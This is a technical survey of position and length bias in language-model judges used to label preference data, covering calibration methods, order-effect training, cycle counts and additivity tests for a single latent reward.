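| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The instruction made five of the six judges less consistent. CalibraEval had the highest average for every judge, though it barely changed GPT-4o's. It also raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.6 points, for the three judges whose accuracy Li and colleagues report in the main results.

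CalibraEval learned g from the full set of test pairs, without their labels. With ChatGPT, learning g from 10% of the pairs gave more than 85% of the improvement, so most pairs in a large dataset could need only one call each.

Pride divides by a fixed average, which multiplies the odds by a constant and so subtracts the same b from the log-odds of every pair. Its gains may be smaller because a constant b is too simple, or because Pride tends to underestimate b. For a judge with b = 1 and equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4, the average probability for the first position is 0.62, which corresponds to a b of only 0.48. A fairer test would compare CalibraEval with a properly fitted constant.

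### When one constant is not enough

Even after CalibraEval, the four weaker judges had kappas between 27.6 and 45.8. The method uses token probabilities, so random sampling of verdicts cannot explain the disagreement. Some of it comes from the method, because the only input to g is the probability of "A", which doesn't show whether A came first or second. If position matters separately from the letter, no useful increasing function can satisfy both rules. The rest probably comes from order effects that vary between pairs with the same raw probability.

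A constant b cannot correct such variation, and it can bias labels that had no order effect. Suppose a judge has no order effect on mathematics prompts and b = 2 on writing prompts, with equal numbers of each. Averaging the estimates from token probabilities gives b = 1. Subtracting this leaves the writing labels favouring the first response by 1 and makes the mathematics labels favour the second response by 1.

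If the pipeline shows the answers in random order, these leftovers do not consistently favour either response, but they shrink small reward gaps in the same way as averaging probabilities does. Before the correction, training would learn small gaps at full size for mathematics and at 0.42 of their size for writing. After it, training would learn them at 0.79 of their size for both. The correction puts the two kinds of prompt on the same scale but makes the mathematics labels worse. With a fixed order, the leftovers shift the rewards, so a pipeline should randomise the order even if it also subtracts b.

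Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on simulated judges whose order effect varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while still fitting one b per judge. At a standard deviation of 1, the error in the fitted b rose from 0.039 to 0.114, and Kendall's τ with the human ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. That was still better than the 0.89 from 800 human comparisons alone. DIAL also outperformed the version without an order term at every level of variation.

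The simulated conditions were favourable because each judge compared each pair of items about 110 times, normally in both orders, and the variation was random. In a preference dataset with one verdict per pair, the order effect that remains after correction passes directly into the label.

Log-odds averaging avoids this problem because it cancels the order effect within each pair, as does the consistency filter when the judge samples its verdicts. Subtracting one constant takes fewer calls but is accurate only to the extent that b is stable.

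To check that assumption, a developer can sort the swapped pairs used to estimate b by task, language or response length, and calculate ½ · ln(F/S) for each group. Cai and colleagues' method also provides confidence intervals for b and a test of whether two judges have the same b. A developer could adapt that test to compare groups of prompts. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, each group needs its own b.

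Cai and colleagues found a subgroup problem of this kind, but in the rewards rather than b. On Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, with all the available human labels, their test always rejected the ranking fitted to the whole dataset and never rejected one fitted to those prompts alone.

Like averaging and filtering, subtracting b leaves a preference for long answers in place.

### Training the judge to ignore order

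Developers can also train the judge to have a smaller order effect. Rewarding it only for giving the same verdict in both orders is risky, because a judge that always picks the longer response would earn the full reward. The reward therefore has to include correctness too, as in *J4R*. *FairJudge*, which Cai and colleagues cite, also reduces bias by training the judge.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe in more detail how position bias changed during training. Their judge for Chinese creative writing first writes a critique of two responses and then scores each from 0 to 10. Like Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), they trained their judge by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

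The first training examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged 1,000 pairs in both orders and gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders. These examples were balanced, but the judge trained on them favoured the second response, so balancing and filtering a training set does not guarantee a judge without an order effect.

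They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge on pairs shown in both orders. The judge earned +1 for scoring the preferred response higher, or less if the margin was under 2 points, and −1 for scoring it lower. A judge that always picks the first response is right on half of such data and earns an average reward of zero, so training discourages this. During this stage, the share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%.

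The share still fluctuated from batch to batch, so Jia and colleagues added a position-bias weight. When the judge is correct, the weight scales the signal that reinforces its answer according to the other verdicts in the batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first position, a correct verdict for a response in first position counts 40/50 = 0.8 as much, and a correct verdict for one in second position counts 60/50 = 1.2 as much. The weight made the share visibly steadier, but the share also moved towards 50% without it.

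Order can change a judge's verdict on many pairs even when the first position wins 50% of the time, because opposite order effects on different pairs can cancel. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. The first position wins twice on 40 pairs (F = 40%), the second position wins twice on another 40 (S = 40%), and the same response wins both times on the remaining 20. Each position wins 100 of the 200 verdicts, so the first-position share is 50%, but the verdict flipped on 80% of the pairs. The share depends only on F − S, while the flip rate is F + S when the judge must choose a winner.

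The position-bias weight has the same limitation because it uses only counts for the whole batch. A judge that favoured the first response on essays and the second on text messages could look balanced in every batch, so the weight would not correct either bias. A constant b would also be close to zero for such a judge, so subtracting it would change almost nothing.

Accuracy does not determine the flip rate either. The *Writing-Zero* judge was right on 57.5% of pairs in a test of creative writing and 54.8% in a test of everyday writing. When pairs are shown in both orders, a flip gives one right and one wrong verdict, so an accuracy of 57.5% is compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 85%. Jia and colleagues report the position share and the accuracy but not the flip rate. Measuring it requires the same pairs in both orders, which the balanced training data already contained.

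## Whether the repaired labels fit a single latent reward

The repairs so far address verdicts that depend on which response came first. A reward model's loss also assumes that one number per response explains every label, which is true only if the labels meet two requirements.

The first concerns a single pair. The probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must sum to one, whichever response comes first. A judge with Δ = 1 and b = 2 breaks this rule, because it gives A 0.95 when A comes first and B 0.73 when B comes first. Averaging over both orders gives 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. The two averages always sum to one because they are computed from the same two queries.

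The second requirement, additivity, applies to three or more responses. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Swapping cannot enforce this, because it only changes how the judge sees one pair. For example, a judge could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.73 in both orders. This judge has no order effect and its preferred response never flips, but its log-odds around the loop add up to about 3 instead of 0. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts one half for every pair.

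Averaging can also break additivity by itself, even for a judge whose comparisons do come from one latent reward. Take three responses with rewards of 2 (A), 1 (B) and 0 (C), and a judge with b = 2:

- For A against B and for B against C, the gap is 1, so the average is again 0.61, which is 0.45 in log-odds.
- For A against C, the two orders give σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and σ(0) = 0.50. The average is 0.74, which is 1.05 in log-odds.

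The two smaller gaps add up to 0.90, not 1.05. The table gives the same calculation for other order effects and for a triangle twice as wide.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Order effect b | A over B plus B over C | A over C | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 4.7 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 0.24 |
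| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.74 | 0.63 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

### Why averaged probabilities almost never fit

Cai and colleagues prove that the mismatch is the general case. Averaging shrinks narrow gaps by a larger proportion than wide ones, so g(Δ), the log-odds of the averaged probability at a true gap of Δ, is nonlinear. But additivity on a triangle with gaps x and y requires g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).

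A straight line through zero satisfies this for all x and y, but a smooth curve like g does so only at exceptional points, for example when two of the three responses are exactly tied. Their Proposition B.4 therefore states that if b is not zero and the compared pairs include a triangle, no set of rewards reproduces the averaged probabilities, except for special reward values that a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

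They add that the fit can still be good, though not exact. When b is small, g(Δ) is close to Δ − (b²/2) · tanh(Δ/2), so the error is at most about b²/2. For b = 0.22, the size fitted for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this bound is 0.024. When the gaps are narrow, g is close to a straight line with a slope below one, so averaging multiplies every reward by roughly the same factor, which preserves additivity. A triangle with rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 misses additivity by only 0.003 at b = 2.

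A reward model can fit the averaged labels closely even where the mismatch is visible. Trained on the three averaged labels from the first triangle (b = 2), it would place neighbouring responses 0.50 apart and the outer two 0.99 apart, and its predicted probabilities would be within about 0.01 of the labels. On the wider triangle the error is about 0.025. The shrinkage does more harm, because the fitted gaps in the first triangle are about half the true ones.

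Under the additive order model, averaging log-odds, subtracting the order bias b and filtering sampled verdicts all avoid the mismatch with a single latent reward. Tie labels have this mismatch when the loss is plain cross-entropy.

Additivity can't fail in a dataset with two responses per prompt, because any soft label strictly between 0 and 1 matches some reward gap exactly. It can fail once the pipeline compares several responses to the same prompt. If all pairs are compared, four responses form four triangles in which the gaps must add up, and nine responses form 84.

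### Cycles from noise

The most visible failure of additivity is a cycle, often called non-transitivity, in which the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A judge that samples its verdicts can produce cycles by chance even if it has a latent reward, so a cycle does not prove that it lacks one. If three responses are equally good, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no order effect, a cycle still occurs 13% of the time.

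When one latent reward explains the verdicts, cycles arise only by chance, and the cycle "A over B over C over A" is as likely as its reverse. The ratio of their probabilities equals e raised to the sum of the log-odds around the loop, which is zero in this case. A systematic cycle keeps the same direction when the judge compares the same three responses again.

More evidence per pair reduces chance cycles. Consistency filtering also reduces them, because it doubles the rewards. Among triangles with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in which all three pairs survive filtering, only 2.8% contain a cycle, whatever the order effect. Neither method changes a systematic cycle.

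Ties complicate the count of violations because a judge with a latent reward can tie two answers that are close but not equal. The earlier judge has such a reward, yet at temperature 0 with b = 0.8 it ties A with B and B with C, while A beats C. Many studies count this as a violation because they treat a tie as equality, which would require A to tie with C.

### Cycles that remain after averaging

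Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured preference cycles in judges whose order effect had already been averaged out. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They ran each judge at temperature 0, twice in each order, and averaged the resulting probabilities to get the final preference. They then chose four sets of three models based on how close the models' overall win rates were.

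They counted violations in two ways, once treating any averaged probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and once always picking a winner. The table gives the share of prompts with a violation.

| Differences between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wide | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
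| First wide, second narrow | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| First narrow, second wide | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| Both narrow | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

The counting rule affects the results more than the choice of judge does. Responses with rewards of 0.16, 0.08 and 0 would give pairwise preference probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54. The rule counts these as two ties and a win, although one latent reward explains all three. This especially affects GPT-3.5-Turbo, because many of its averaged preferences are close to one half. The "no ties" columns are better evidence about latent rewards, and they show real cycles on fewer than 3% of prompts.

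The averaged probability favours whichever response has the positive mean log-odds. If the mean log-odds are additive, an order effect therefore cannot cause a cycle, even if b differs from pair to pair. Apart from small random variation between repeated calls, a cycle after averaging must come from mean log-odds that are not additive.

Nearly all of the cycles involved a pair that flipped. In the set with two narrow differences, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences held in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts, and only one of these prompts had a cycle. Of the other 588 prompts, 22 had one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to the cycles, along with the judge's own inconsistent criteria. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that flipped pairs are mostly close ones, where the averaged probability is near one half and a small departure from additivity can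 change the winner.

Asking the judge to reason first raised the number of prompts with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but also the number with cycles from 23 to 47. The extra cycles fit the tendency of reasoning to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. When the judge's preference flips with answer order, the averaged winner then depends on a tiny difference between two opposite extremes. A checklist written separately for each prompt left the number of prompts with cycles at 23.

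Xu, Ruis and colleagues also propose a measure of additivity, which uses two pairs to predict the third and scores the difference. GPT-4-Turbo scores 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26, where zero is a perfect fit. These values are hard to use because the score includes the mismatch in Proposition B.4 if the inputs are averaged probabilities, and the order effect if they are single-order probabilities. The published prediction formula also has its sign reversed, probably a misprint.

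The judge preferences, averaged over all prompts, contained no cycles among the 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus. A single reward per model predicts 68% for the last comparison, because GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied. But even if the log-odds are additive for each prompt, the log-odds of the averaged win rates need not be, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. Averaging over answer orders has the same effect.

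#### Two more measurements

Wang, Zhang and Choi counted violations on MT-Bench both with hard verdicts, where a flip counts as a tie, and with averaged probabilities.

| Judge | Hard verdicts, reasons first | Hard verdicts, direct answer | Averaged probabilities, reasons first | Averaged probabilities, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4% | 21.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

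For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the probabilities removes more than four fifths of the violations. Most of the violations in the hard-verdict columns probably come from tie labels on flipped pairs, as in the example with b = 0.8. More violations remain when the judge reasons first, as with GPT-4-Turbo.

The SAGE benchmark of Feng and colleagues also scores all 30 verdicts on a question at once (15 pairs in both orders). The score is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all 30 to agree with one ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard half, scores range from 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 8.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

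Most of this only repeats the inconsistency rate. If a judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, no ranking can match both, so every inconsistent pair adds at least one to the score. Subtracting the inconsistent pairs leaves the changes needed for other reasons:

| Judge, hard half | Inconsistent pairs per question | Smallest number of changes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
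| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.60 | 8.87 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.96 | 7.69 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.90 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| Human annotators (50 questions) | 4.98 | 6.52 | 1.54 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's mean remainder of 0.33 implies that at most about a third of the questions needed any extra change, since the remainder for each question is a whole number. The remainder understates the problem because each inconsistent pair is counted in whichever direction best fits the ranking, which can lower the remainder more for a judge with many such pairs. The human remainder is the highest, but like the human inconsistency rate, it includes disagreement between people.

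Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. A judge that compares A and B on accuracy but B and C on tone could produce a systematic cycle. To test the idea, they had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. The inconsistency rate fell by 16.1% and the ranking score by 11.0%. If inconsistent pairs make up about 90% of the ranking score, as they roughly do for every model on the hard half, fewer flips alone should have lowered it by more than 14%. The rubric therefore seems to have reduced flips without reducing the other contradictions, so the result is weak evidence that it fixes cycles.

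Another approach is to clean the labels. *ELSPR* (2025) represents a judge's preferences as a tournament graph, whose arrows show which response won each comparison, and uses it to remove non-transitive preferences from the data that trains evaluators. Removing them would make the labels easier to fit, but they are most common among close responses, so this could also remove close comparisons, much as consistency filtering does.

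### A triangle test

Developers can check additivity for their own judge before they label a dataset. The test needs a few hundred prompts from the real pipeline with three responses each, and it works best with a judge that answers directly and returns token probabilities:

1. Ask the judge about all three pairs in both orders, which takes six calls per prompt.
2. For each pair, average the two log-odds. This cancels the order effect, even if it differs between pairs.
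3. Add the averages around the loop: A over B, plus B over C, plus C over A.
4. Repeat some of the calls without changing anything, to see how much the total varies by chance.

If the labels fit a single latent reward, the total is zero. For the judge with b = 2 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the averaged log-odds are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. Repeating step 3 with the log-odds of the averaged probabilities gives a total of −0.15, and this mismatch comes only from averaging the probabilities. Comparing the two totals on real data separates errors caused by the repair from errors caused by the judge.

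The total also measures how badly a reward model will fit. The closest set of rewards spreads the error roughly evenly, leaving each pair with about a third of it. A total of 0.15 means an error of about 0.05 in each pair's log-odds, or roughly one percentage point when the probability is near 0.50. A total of 3 means an error of about 1, enough to move a probability from 0.73 to 0.50.

The sign of the total depends on which response gets which letter, so real departures from zero can cancel when the totals are averaged over prompts. One solution is to average the squared totals. Another is to order the responses in every triangle by something other than the verdicts, such as from longest to shortest, and go around the triangle in that order. With this length ordering, a mean that differs from zero points to a systematic pattern related to length.

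Sampling error is a much bigger problem with a judge that returns only verdicts. If the pipeline draws 20 verdicts per order from the judge above, or 120 calls for one triangle, the standard error of the total is still about 1.2, compared with 0.7 for a judge without an order effect. A single triangle can therefore reveal only very large departures from additivity. The constant that pipelines add to avoid infinite log-odds also shrinks the largest gap most, so the total can drift from zero even if the judge is additive. The safest check is to fit one reward per response and an order effect, generate verdicts from the fitted model, and run the same test on them. If the real totals are no larger than the simulated ones, the data give no reason to reject a single reward.

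A developer whose judge fails the test could have it score each response separately, since differences between scores are always additive. This may raise or lower accuracy. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments on RewardBench, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared responses and 88.0% when it scored them one at a time, while Llama-3.1-8B was right on 74.2% and 79.3%. The two formats can also give quite different labels. On the hard half of SAGE, GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between its scores and its own pairwise verdicts, at 41.5%. Ties between scores may explain part of the disagreement.

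### Length and style inside a perfect fit

A judge can pass the triangle test and still favor answers for the wrong reasons, since one that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. More than 96% of the prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged had at least one flipped pair, but its averaged preferences formed cycles on no more than 2% of them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that once averaging had removed the position effect, other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decided the outcome.

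Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, explain why comparisons alone cannot remove such a taste. They add a covariate x to the order model, which is 1 if a response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse:

log-odds that A wins when shown first = (θ_A − θ_B) + c · (x_A − x_B) + κ

Here θ is the real quality of a response, c is the bonus that the judge gives for elaboration, and κ is the order effect, called b elsewhere. Swapping the responses changes the sign of κ relative to A, so we can estimate it separately from θ and c. The bonus stays with the response when the order changes, so none of the repairs removes it, and the differences in c sum to zero around every triangle of responses.

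Suppose A is elaborate with a quality of 1, B is terse with a quality of 1.5, and c = 1. The judge's gap is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 in favour of A. The gap is also 0.5 if A's quality is 2 and c = 0. More generally, adding any δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting δ from c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum θ + c · x, which is the judge's latent reward.

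They checked this with a profile likelihood, which fixes c at some value, refits everything else, and measures how well the model fits the verdicts. Across 48 pools of judgments from four judges, moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 0.0000, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. This result follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the fitting code agrees with the theory.

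Fitting this model with a statistical prior still produces an estimate of c, but the estimate comes from the prior. Under the usual prior, quality and elaboration are unrelated, so any link between elaboration and winning counts as bias. In a simulation that varied the true correlation between quality and elaboration, the correction helped when the correlation was below about 0.45 and hurt when it was above. In other settings, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

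Real data show the same split. On a benchmark built so that elaboration was unrelated to quality, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as simple win counts without the vote. Correcting for length raised the figure to 85%. But on SummEval, where people rate longer summaries higher, the correction lowered the figure from 52% to 43%, and on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, from 58% to 52%.

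#### Rendering the same content twice

One can measure c by comparing a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If both versions have the same quality θ, θ cancels, and the log-odds for the elaborate version are c plus or minus the order effect. Averaging the log-odds over both orders then leaves only c.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues built pools in this way and fitted the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a shared one. With separate qualities, the data again contained no information about c. With shared qualities, the log-likelihood varied over the same range of c by 10.8 for 8 pieces of content and by 172.7 for 40. A difference of 10.8 means the worst value of c makes the verdicts about 49,000 times less likely than the best.

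A labelling pipeline could do the same by having a model lengthen a few hundred responses without adding content. The judge would compare each response with its longer version in both orders, and the pipeline would subtract the measured bonus from its labels. Token probabilities would help when a judge's preference is very strong. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the elaborate version in 100% of equal-quality pairs, and from that win rate one can tell only that c is large, not how large.

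This design assumes that elaboration has no value. If the longer version is clearer, the measured bonus includes a benefit readers value, and subtracting all of it would penalise good explanations. Determining how much of the bonus is deserved requires labels from people or another trusted source.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose that a developer collect a small set of trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. They tested this rule 6,000 times for each number of labels. With five labels, it wrongly applied the correction twice, and with ten or more it never did. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was irrelevant to quality, so it often left the bias in place.
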